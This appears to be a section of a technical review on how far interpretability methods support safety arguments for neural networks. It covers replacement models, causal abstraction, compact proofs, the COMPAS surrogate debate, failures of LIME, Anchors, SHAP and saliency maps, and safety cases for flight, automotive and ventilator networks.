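Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method and shared results on Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform. Training a transcoder for a small model has also become practical outside large companies. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, in 17 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for that model and GPT-2.

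Changing which features may be active also helps. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) allows 360 active features per token across all layers combined, and reaches a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. Giving each layer a fixed share of the 360 lowered the replacement score by only 0.04.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried separate transcoders for each layer. On the representative prompt, these had a replacement score of 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the cross-layer version. However, a cross-layer feature can hide steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, while the cross-layer version collapsed this into one step. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the model works through the longer chain.

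*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) has the highest agreement reported. It uses replacement models for language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. At the smallest size, the replacement chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier 50%, which came from a test that excluded easy prompts. Agreement also depends on how a study handles error terms, since keeping them all would guarantee a match.

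The paper found no circuit of a certain kind in the smallest model, and it uses the 98.7% figure to rule out a poor replacement as the reason. That conclusion is too strong, because the replacement can produce the same tokens as the original model without sharing its circuit.

### When a description matches under intervention

Causal abstraction gives a stricter test of whether a simple description fits a network. The researcher pairs each variable in the description with a part of the network, makes the same change to both, and compares the results. Let $b$ and $s$ be two inputs, $h$ a part of the network $f$, and $Z$ the matching variable in the description $H$. The description passes the test on this pair if

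$$f(b;\ h \leftarrow h(s)) = H(b;\ Z \leftarrow Z(s)).$$

The left side is the network's output on $b$ when $h$ is set to the value it takes on $s$, and the right side is the same for the description. Setting $h$ this way is called an interchange intervention.

The simple braking tree fails the test. Its condition "is $x_1$ above 2?" corresponds to the first hidden unit, and its condition on $x_2$ to the second. Input $b$ has readings 0.5 and 1.8, and input $s$ has readings 1.8 and 0.5. Neither the tree nor the network brakes on either input. If we copy the first unit's value from $s$ into the run on $b$, both units output 0.8, the sum is 1.6, and the network brakes. Making the same copy in the tree changes nothing, because the answer is "no" for both inputs, so the tree still does not brake. The description "add up how far each reading exceeds 1, and brake if the total is above 1" passes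 the test for every pair of inputs.

A developer can try only some interventions but wants to know the effects of the rest. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Their networks take images of three handwritten digits in red or green ink. If the first digit is below 5, the network should report whether the left of the other two digits is at least 5. Otherwise, it should report whether the right one is. In the images available to the auditor, large digits are always red and small ones always green, so a network that uses colour gives the same answers as one that uses shape.

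Each network has one internal unit for each of three digits. Each unit might respond to shape, to colour, only to both together, or to either, which gives $4^3 = 64$ possible descriptions of the network. The method finds the smallest intervention on which the remaining descriptions disagree, runs it on the network, and discards the descriptions that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no intervention up to a set size separates those that remain. If the correct description was among the 64, all the remaining descriptions must agree with the network on every intervention up to that size, including ones the method never ran.

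Networks that had learned to read colour were right on every ordinary test image. The intended description, in which every unit reads shape, was nevertheless wrong about 52% of interventions of up to two changes on these networks. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that any description chosen from ordinary images alone, however many are used, would be wrong about at least 36% of these interventions for some network that fits the images equally well. Their method needed at most six image edits, the fewest that can distinguish 64 possibilities with yes-or-no answers.

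They also planted known descriptions in 20 networks by training each unit to follow a chosen table. The certificates recovered the full set of tables on 98% of images, and the table for an individual digit 99.5% of the time. In the other cases, the network did not follow its planted table on some digit, and the certificate correctly matched the network, since training a network to follow a rule does not guarantee that it will. No certificate was wrong in any of the 53,496 runs where the correct description was among the candidates.

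The guarantee fails when none of the candidates is correct. Khanzadeh and colleagues built ten networks in which the unit for the first digit indicates the digit's size, but the output is computed through a second, hidden route that doesn't use that unit. In every candidate the unit affected the output, so the method never tested whether it did. With interventions on the units and up to two changes allowed, every certificate for these networks was void. Running 20 random interventions afterwards exposed 93% of the void certificates, and 69% in a version with continuous shades of ink. A developer therefore needs some random tests as well as the efficient ones.

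These networks had one unit per digit by design. In a language model, a concept may be spread over many units, and the researcher must first work out which parts of the model correspond to it. Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that finding a separating intervention can be as hard as the logic puzzles that make rule checking difficult.

### Compact proofs

An explanation of how a network works can also shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

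The simplest proof of a network's accuracy runs it on all $64^4$ sequences, about 17 million. Gross and colleagues found that they could check far fewer cases by using an explanation of how the networks work. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest dominates, and the head then copies what it attends to. Wherever this explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst possible value, so its guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation does, however, lower the accuracy that the proof can guarantee.

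One shortcut needs only part of the explanation. If one of these networks answers correctly on every sequence made from the original sequence's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers, it also answers correctly on the original sequence. Shorter proofs also replace the attention scores with a simple approximation that depends only on the size of the attended number. The table shows the average results.

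| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation, with careful error limits | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder error limits | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less calculation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Among proofs of about the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple approximation. The guaranteed accuracy can therefore be used to grade the explanation without a person having to judge how convincing it sounds.

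The main obstacle to applying such proofs to larger models is that small errors add up. If ten parts of a network are each off by up to 1 in unrelated directions, the total error is usually around 3, but a proof that doesn't account for how the errors combine must allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the combined error limit was so large that the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out.

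*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, and cites further work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. A proof for a language model would also need precise definitions of a right answer and of the distribution of prompts, both of which exist for the task of finding the largest number. The method can in principle handle scores other than accuracy, including a score for obeying a safety rule, but a guarantee of 95.3% would be far too low for a rule that a model must never break.

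### Rules for attention heads

Friedman and colleagues extract readable rules from a real language model, GPT-2 small, but only for its attention heads. They first break each head's output into features, using a sparse autoencoder, which is similar to a transcoder but reconstructs its own input. They then use the head's weights to calculate which pairs of earlier and current tokens activate a feature. There are three types of rule:

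- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one token follows another at any distance. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses a feature when a certain token is present. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, but not if "twitter" appears in the sequence.
- A counting rule depends on how often a token appears. One feature becomes more active as "games" is repeated.

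About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. The rules have exceptions, in which a word such as "twitter" suppresses the feature. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and these exceptions are hard to find that way because they are missing from those texts. Friedman and colleagues found them from the weights and confirmed the effect by inserting the suppressing word into other sequences. Such exceptions are common even in the first layer, but the paper gives the share of features that have them as over a quarter, over a third and a majority in different places.

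The test made the rules look more accurate than they would be in use. Half of the examples were those that activated the feature most, and the other half did not activate it at all. If a rule is right on 95% of each half, 95% of its positive predictions in the test are correct, but only 16% would be correct in ordinary text if the feature is active on one token in 100. The examples also came from the autoencoders' training data, and simplified transformers can match the original on familiar data but fail on new data.

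The rules leave out the MLPs, and in later layers their conditions refer to other features instead of words. A reader can therefore use them to understand one step of the model's calculation, but not to predict its answer. Researchers have also written short programs for single networks, but Gross and colleagues note that Michaud and colleagues did this with recurrent networks whose hidden state has only two numbers.

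### Applying the 2026 survey's criteria

Barez and colleagues propose judging all such methods on five dimensions. One is whether people understand the explanation, and the other four concern how the explanation relates to the model.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and effects |
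| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Share of performance that a reconstruction recovers |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across random seeds or rewordings of a prompt |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Loss of performance when they are disabled, compared with disabling random parts |

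The survey sets no pass marks, and says that any thresholds would need calibration.

Replacement models do best on attribution and causal validity, because researchers can check a graph by intervening on the original model. After such a check, a developer can reasonably claim that certain features influenced an answer. A safety case for a frontier model usually needs broader claims, such as that the model refuses every request of some kind, and replacement models are too incomplete to support them. Even with a replacement score of 0.8, a fifth of the influence on an answer starts at error terms that nobody can interpret, and the malware example suggests that the share is higher for the unusual prompts an attacker would choose. Compact proofs avoid this problem by assuming the worst about whatever the explanation omits, but so far they have done this only for very small networks.

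Claims that name a feature also have a stability problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature for saying "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and features were more specific in larger transcoders. A developer who found a feature for "harmful requests" and showed that it triggers refusal might therefore have evidence about only some harmful requests, and a transcoder of a different size might group harmful requests differently.

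## Explanations that misdescribed the network

Researchers have documented many explanations that looked convincing but misdescribed the model. Some of the best-known cases involve models other than neural networks, including a commercial risk score and sets of decision trees. These cases are still relevant because most of the explanation methods use only a model's inputs and outputs and would work the same way on a neural network.

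### COMPAS and race

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe, which trades as equivant, keeps the formula secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) that they fitted to 6,172 defendants. The regression used race, sex, age, prior offences, the type of charge, and whether the person later reoffended to predict whether COMPAS rated that person above "low" risk. It is a global surrogate for COMPAS, although it used later offences, which had not happened when the COMPAS scores were calculated.

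In the regression, being black had a weight of 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by $e^{0.477}$, or about 1.61. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other factors being equal. That percentage is correct only for the regression's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. His chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. If a white defendant's chance is 50%, an otherwise identical black defendant's chance is 61.7%, which is only 23% higher.

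*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objected that a surrogate can match a model almost perfectly and still use completely different features. In these data, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a regression can give weight to race even if COMPAS uses only the other two. In the same way, the hospital's extracted rule used sedation when the network used the ventilator mode. Rudin's objection applies to anyone who takes the weight as evidence of what the COMPAS formula uses. It does not refute ProPublica's sentence, which is about which defendants get higher scores.

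Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula. They reasoned that people with no criminal history should have the lowest score for their age. These lowest scores would lie on a straight line if the score depended linearly on age, as Northpointe's guide for practitioners implied. Instead, they lay on a curve that fell steeply for young adults and then flattened. The researchers subtracted this curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder. Their best model had a typical error of 0.506 with race as an input and 0.520 without it, so race added very little to its accuracy.

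They also say that ProPublica's regression wrongly assumed a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published table uses three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The criticism still has some force, because the regression treats everyone aged 25 to 45 alike, while the score falls by about 0.8 points across that band by the team's own estimate. Black defendants in the data tend to be younger, so some of the weight on race may reflect age differences within the bands.

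Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, take this as a sign that they were right about the curve. Northpointe also pointed out that Rudin et al. had kept age at first arrest among the inputs when they tested whether any effect of age remained. Only the company can settle what COMPAS uses. The public data include none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that are used to calculate the general score, so race could be a proxy for those items in any surrogate.

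Other surrogates of COMPAS conflict with this reconstruction. A surrogate in *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), fitted to the same county's scores, predicted low risk for defendants aged 18 and 19, whereas the curve gives the youngest defendants the highest scores. The paper warns that COMPAS may use features missing from the data.

Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, avoided relying on a single surrogate. They considered every model in a flexible class that predicted the COMPAS violence score about as well as a reference model, allowing roughly 10% more error. For each group of features they calculated

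$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{error after shuffling those features among defendants}}{\text{original error}},$$

where 1 means that the model does not rely on the features at all. Reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior offences and type of charge from 1.77 to 3.61. An analyst could therefore have fitted a good surrogate that ignored race and sex, or one whose error rose by half without them. No good surrogate in the class ignored age and criminal record. For these ranges to apply to COMPAS itself, the class must contain a model that relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders can't check.

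*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) also found accurate models that do not rely on race, but these predicted reoffending instead of the COMPAS score, so they are weaker evidence about COMPAS.

ProPublica's other main finding was that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants above low risk. These figures come directly from scores and outcomes, so Rudin's objection to surrogates does not apply to them. Critics dispute what the figures mean. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age would look just as unfair by this measure, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, concludes that the reporting failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

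Everyone in this dispute was trying to find out what COMPAS does, but an interested party can offer a surrogate that closely matches a model while hiding its real criteria. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) warn about this kind of misuse in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*.

### Rules stated too broadly

An explanation can also name relevant features but overstate their effect. For the braking network, Anchors might return the rule "if both readings are above 1.4, the network brakes". With readings spread evenly from 0 to 3, the rule is right in 99.2% of the cases it covers. It fails when both readings are above 1.4 but add up to 3 or less, such as 1.45 and 1.5. For a vehicle whose readings are spread evenly from 1.4 to 1.6, the rule is right only half the time.

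*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) reports tests on boosted trees, which are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The researchers trained the models on five public datasets and ran LIME and Anchors on every distinct record. They then used a solver to search for exceptions, which are inputs that meet an explanation's conditions but get a different answer from the model. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) adds figures for SHAP. The table shows the share of explanations with at least one exception.

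| Dataset | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Reoffending in North Carolina | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| COMPAS defendants | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

In one example, a small model classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this with the rule that the model classifies an animal as a reptile if it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Ignatiev and colleagues print the whole model, and it never uses hair or teeth, so two of the rule's four conditions have no effect on the classification.

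Their program repaired the rule to "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". This rule holds for every possible input because its conditions keep the scores of all the other classes low, but it omits venom, the only feature that affects the model's score for reptiles. A proved rule can therefore leave out the feature a reader would most want to know about.

The percentages in the table come from a test that is strict for all three methods. LIME and SHAP return weights, with no guarantee that the top features determine the prediction. The audit turned those weights into rules that neither method had stated. Anchors does return a rule, but the rule is meant to have only high precision, which one exception among millions of inputs does not contradict. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the strict test by quoting the original definition of an anchor,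 under which changes to the other features "do not matter". But that definition also says that the rule anchors the prediction "locally", so it does not clearly cover distant inputs.

Some exceptions are also impossible in practice, such as an animal with feathers that gives milk. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) used background knowledge extracted from the data to exclude them. On most datasets, more than 80% of SHAP's explanations, 60% of Anchors' and 40% of LIME's then held. Excluding these inputs made the methods look much better, but many explanations still failed. The toad was a real record, so background knowledge would not have excluded it.

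A fairer test for Anchors is to measure how often its rules hold. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this for small binarized neural networks, whose weights and unit outputs are all either −1 or 1. Such a network can be translated exactly into a logical formula, so a program can estimate a rule's precision by counting the inputs that satisfy the rule and how many of those get the stated answer. They selected rules that Anchors had rated about 99% precise. Ignatiev reports the averages over 300 samples.

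| Dataset | Anchors' own estimate | Counted over all inputs | Counted near the explained input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 99% | 67% | 81% |
| Loans | 99% | 87% | 92% |
| Reoffending | 99% | 75% | 80% |

The last column shows that the rules fell short even near the explained input, which answers the objection that Anchors is meant to be local. On the income data, the stated error rate was 1%, but the counted rate was 19%. The counts are approximate and in theory could each be off by a factor of 1.8, although Narodytska and colleagues cite tests in which the typical error was about 4%.

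The two estimates also use different distributions. The count treats every combination of features as equally likely, while Anchors draws its own samples, so 99% and 67% could both be correct. Anyone quoting the 99% in a safety case would need to show that Anchors' samples resemble the inputs the network will receive in service.

### Maps that barely changed when the weights did

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that, according to some method, mattered most to a network's answer. A program that only detects edges would also outline the object in the image, though it contains no information about the network. Yet people tend to judge saliency maps by whether they highlight the right object. In an example from Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph of a dog.

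*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and computing the saliency map again. The paper does this for all layers at once, for one layer after another, and for single layers separately. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. For the linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a gradient-based method returns $(w_1, w_2)$, so any change to the weights changes the explanation. A second check trains a network on randomly assigned labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

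According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both checks. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods produced very similar maps whether the network had been trained on correct or random labels. The review also notes that numerical measures of similarity sometimes separated maps that looked alike. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on how one compares the maps.

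*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the weight test also depends on the images. If an image shows only a digit on a blank background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the weights are. The paper therefore used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each trained network's maps highlighted the object it had learned to name and differed from those of a random network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a method that sharpens gradient maps, both passed these modified checks. The paper concludes that the checks give no reason to prefer either method.

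A map that stays the same after randomisation is therefore poor evidence about the network on those images, but this does not show that the method fails everywhere. Passing the randomisation test is even weaker evidence, because a method that used the weights only to generate random noise would produce new noise from new weights and so pass.

Researchers still sometimes conclude too much when an explanation passes the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, an image transformer designed to show how much each patch of the image contributes. Randomising the weights changed the maps a lot, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test shows only that the maps depend on the weights. The two-object images provide a more direct check because the researchers know which object determines the right answer.

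### Simplified models that matched only on familiar data

Researchers usually judge a simplified version of a network by whether it gives the same outputs as the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman and colleagues simplified small transformers with techniques such as dimensionality reduction, which replaces a list of numbers with a shorter one that preserves most of the variation in the data. They then compared each simplified model with its original on familiar inputs and on inputs that differed systematically from the training data. The simplified models consistently matched the originals better on the familiar inputs.

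Suppose that in all the braking network's recorded journeys, the second reading stays below 1. The second hidden unit is then always off, so reducing the two numbers to one would keep only the first unit's output. The simplified network matches the original on every recorded input, but on a new road where the readings are 0 and 3, the original brakes and the simplified version doesn't.

Kolen's automata, which matched a network for six steps and then failed, have the same weakness. So does a linear surrogate that misses the network's advantage over simpler models. The problem is harder to notice in Friedman and colleagues' study, because each simplified model was still a transformer with only one component altered, such as an attention head. The researchers suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once might widen the gap. Their models were small and trained on a few tasks, so the size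 of the gap in a large language model is still unknown.

### Limits on what importance scores can tell a user

Some failures do not come from a poor choice of method or data. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that give each feature a score and have two properties:

- *Completeness:* the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline value.
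- *Linearity:* if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, such scores do not guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing at predicting how changing an input would affect the output.

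Completeness ties the scores to the network's output at the input and at the baseline, but not to its output at nearby inputs. Suppose the braking network receives readings of 2.5 and 0, with a baseline of 0 for both. Counting braking as 1, SHAP gives the first reading a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. A faulty network that brakes only while the first reading is between 2 and 2.6 gets the same scores on this input. But if the first reading rises to 2.8, the faulty network stops braking while the original continues.

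The theorem assumes that the user has only the scores and that both kinds of network are possible. If the developer can prove that a higher reading never stops the vehicle from braking, this rules out the faulty network and makes the score more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the methods give wrong predictions with significant probability even for models too simple to meet the richness condition. They also apply the theorem to two common uses of importance scores: advising someone how to get a different decision and finding features that a model should not be using.

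Checking an explanation with a second attribution method may not help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar scores. Agreement between two such methods therefore isn't independent confirmation in a safety case.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" now means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. The core proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a version verified by the proof checker Lean. Suppose sedation and ventilator mode are almost interchangeable in the hospital's records, and two training runs give equally accurate networks, one relying more on sedation and the other on mode. A faithful ranking has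 to put sedation first for one network and mode first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Reporting a tie avoids the contradiction, but the ranking is then incomplete.

The proof relies only on the Rashomon property, meaning that equally good models can rank the features differently. For a claim about one trained network, a developer can give up stability, since the ranking has to describe only that network. But retraining the network on the same data could reverse the ranking, so the developer must recompute it for each new version. The theorem matters more for audits like that of COMPAS, where the auditor fits the surrogate and the features are correlated. The auditor's ranking may then depend on which of many equally good surrogates the fitting procedure found.

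### Checks for each failure

Each of these failures has a check that would have exposed it, though not everyone has the access that the check needs.

| Failure | Check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate matches the scores but may use different features | Change one input at a time and rerun the model, or calculate the range of reliance across all surrogates that fit about equally well | Queries for the first, recorded outputs for the second |
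| The rule is too broad | Have a solver search for an exception, or measure the rule's precision on the operating distribution | Weights for the solver, queries for the measurement |
| The explanation hardly depends on the network | Randomise the weights and repeat the explanation, using inputs with more than one thing to highlight | A copy of the network that the checker can alter |
| The simplified model matches only on familiar data | Compare it with the network on inputs that differ systematically from the data used to build it | Queries and new inputs |
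| The scores do not predict the effect of a change | Make the change and run the network | Queries |
| The ranking depends on the training run | Retrain several times and compare the rankings | Training data and code |

ProPublica had access only to recorded scores, so it could not have changed one input and rerun COMPAS. It could have fitted several surrogates, which would have shown that the weight on race was uncertain. Hall and colleagues recommend combining surrogates with methods that work on the model itself, but this also requires access to it.

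Developers could use the randomisation check on extracted rules as well as on saliency maps. If they replace the network's weights with random ones and the extraction method still returns similar rules, the rules describe the data rather than the network. TREPAN would probably pass, because it learns from the network's answers, which would change. Trieu and Son's method is less likely to pass, because it fits its top tree to the correct answers in the training data. Hidden units with random weights still carry information about the inputs, so the method might extract sensible-looking rules from a network that had learned nothing.

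## How safety arguments have used extracted rules and explanations

In published safety arguments, extracted rules and explanations have mostly helped engineers find faults or judge whether a network's behaviour looks reasonable. The arguments rarely establish that the rules or explanations match the network.

### Interval rules for an F-15 flight controller

NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with two kinds of neural network on board. One was fixed before flight and estimated how the aircraft normally responds to its controls. The other kept learning during flight so that the control system could adapt if part of the aircraft failed. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (2004), Darrah, Taylor and Skias examined whether extracted rules could help engineers verify the network that kept learning.

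Each unit of this network stores a point in the space of inputs, and an input belongs to the unit whose point is nearest. This divides the input space into regions, one per unit. The extraction algorithm produces one rule for each region:

1. Train the network and record which unit is nearest to each training input.
2. Group the inputs that share a nearest unit.
3. Find the lowest and highest value of each variable in the group.
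4. Write a rule that applies when every variable lies between those two values. Its conclusion is a category or a range of outputs.

One of the rules applies at speeds from Mach 0.739 to 0.774 and altitudes from 20,271 to 21,234, within narrow ranges of two angles. It gives ranges for four numbers that describe how the aircraft pitches.

Darrah and colleagues compared the ranges in the rules with the input ranges in the project's requirements. For example, speed and altitude should never be zero, so a rule whose range for either includes zero would need investigation. They expected this check to expose a network that had started with two units at zero and developed distorted regions as a result.

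The published algorithm can't expose that fault, because the limits in each rule come from the training inputs and not from the network's regions. Suppose all the training altitudes lie between 19,000 and 22,000. A unit stuck at zero gets no rule if no training input is nearest to it. Otherwise, its rule has limits between 19,000 and 22,000. The comparison therefore checks the range of the training data, which an engineer could read from the data directly. It also doesn't show that the network works only within the required range. Every input has a nearest unit, so the network would return an answer even at an altitude of 60,000, where no rule applies.

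The rules can also have gaps inside the range. For example, none of the three rules printed in the paper applies at Mach 0.75 and an altitude of 20,000. The real regions have sloping boundaries, which rules of this form can't represent. Darrah and colleagues considered describing the regions more exactly, but thought the result might be no easier to understand than the network's weights.

They measured agreement between the rules and the network only on a standard set of 150 iris flowers from three species. The two agreed on 82% of the flowers and disagreed on the other 27. By the transfer bound, a property that every rule satisfied could fail for the network on up to 18% of those flowers. They were still working out how to measure agreement for the flight networks, which they trained on simulator data.

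The network changes during flight, so even if the rules extracted on the ground had matched it perfectly, they would not have stayed accurate. They are out of date after a failure, when the aircraft most depends on what the network has just learned. Darrah and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction to follow the changes. This could help engineers analyse a flight afterwards, but it can't support a claim made before take-off about what the network will learn.

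The rules are more useful for raising questions. In all three printed rules, two of the four outputs are exactly zero. An engineer who noticed this could ask whether those outputs should be inactive, then check the network. Darrah and colleagues propose comparing neighbouring rules to see whether the outputs change smoothly. They conclude that extraction would at least give "some sense of confidence" in the network. Without a measure of agreement on flight data, however, nobody could judge how much confidence was justified.

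### A goal that the rules be sensible

In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) drew up a general safety argument for neural networks in cars, especially those that process camera images. They considered the methods recommended by ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, insufficient for such networks.

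In their diagram, local and global rule extraction support the goal "Extracted rules sensible". This goal supports a higher one, that the network applies sensible reasoning, which helps support the claim that systematic faults are unlikely. Something is "sensible" if experts consider it useful or necessary for the task. For instance, a network that classifies speed limit signs should be able to tell digits apart.

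An expert can confirm that rules are sensible without learning anything about the network. If the extracted rules were the simple braking tree, an expert might well approve them, and the goal would be met even though the network also brakes in cases that the tree misses. The diagram has no goal requiring the rules to match the network or to cover the situations where a mistake would be dangerous.

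The goal can even favour a poor extraction method. If a network recognises some signs by their background, accurate rules would reveal this, and experts would reject them. A method that fits its rules to the correct labels might miss the network's use of the background and produce rules that experts accept.

The argument does not depend on extracted rules alone, because other branches of the diagram cover test performance, robustness to small changes, and formal verification against rules written by experts. Schwalbe and Schels did not extract any rules themselves. Their experiment concerned a related goal, that the network uses the essential concepts. They trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of traffic sign, with 98.2% accuracy, and then trained a small detector to locate digits from the outputs of one hidden layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average overlap between the detected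 area and the true area for the digit 3 was 0.47 with the best training method and 0.01 with the worst. The layer therefore contains some information about digits, but only an intervention could show whether the rest of the network uses it.

Schwalbe and Schels hope to use such detectors to write rules that a solver can check, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian". But a proof of such a rule would apply to the detectors' outputs, so it would be weak evidence about real pedestrians if the detectors were inaccurate. Beyene and Sahu's proof about a simulated car has a similar gap, between the extracted rules and the network.

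### Explanations in a ventilator safety argument

Jia and colleagues filled in their safety argument with results from a trained network and used two kinds of explanation to support the claim that the network is clinically valid.

Jia and colleagues use a ranking of the inputs by DeepLIFT score, averaged over the whole dataset, as evidence for the goal "Valid clinical association demonstrated". The five highest were the sedation score, the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Clinicians and a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators supported the high ranking of these inputs. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero, as expected.

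The same ranking could also mean that the network's predictions reflect clinicians' decisions instead of the patient's condition. Clinicians control the ventilator mode and may change it once they have decided that a patient is nearly ready. Predictions that rely on the mode could then come too late to help, and so fail the safety requirement that they be timely.

Jia and colleagues considered using rules from Anchors for this goal but preferred the ranking. Clinicians want to know which factors drive a prediction, and in complex cases they find it easier to agree on important factors than on rules. Waiting for experts to agree on rules could also delay regulatory approval. Jia and colleagues cite evidence that a clinician may distrust an extracted rule even if it is right on every test case.

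Agreement on a ranking may be easier because a ranking commits the developer to less than a rule does. A network could give sedation the most weight and still clear heavily sedated patients for tube removal. Clinicians might argue about a rule that no patient with a sedation score below −2 is ready, but the developer can test it on the network, and a single counterexample would refute it.

The other kind of explanation is the counterfactual example, an altered input that changes the network's prediction. Jia and colleagues used the case of a 78-year-old woman for whom the network's output was 0.93. Any output above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. A program called DiCE searched for small, plausible changes to the input that would bring the output below 0.5.

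| | Patient | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Features changed | – | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Trial of breathing unaided | no result | successful | successful | successful |
| Pressure setting (PEEP) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ventilator mode | original | changed | changed | changed |

Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five features have to change to reverse the prediction, which they take as a sign of robustness for this patient. But the examples show only that five changes can be enough, and fewer might also work. In the third example, the two changes missing from the table are small. Oxygen saturation falls from 98 to 96, and the volume of each breath rises from 541 to 560. The prediction might well reverse without them, and running the network once more would show whether it does. A developer would need an exhaustive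 search or a solver to rule out every smaller set of changes.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is not enough to show that the network is robust and mark that branch of the argument as unfinished.

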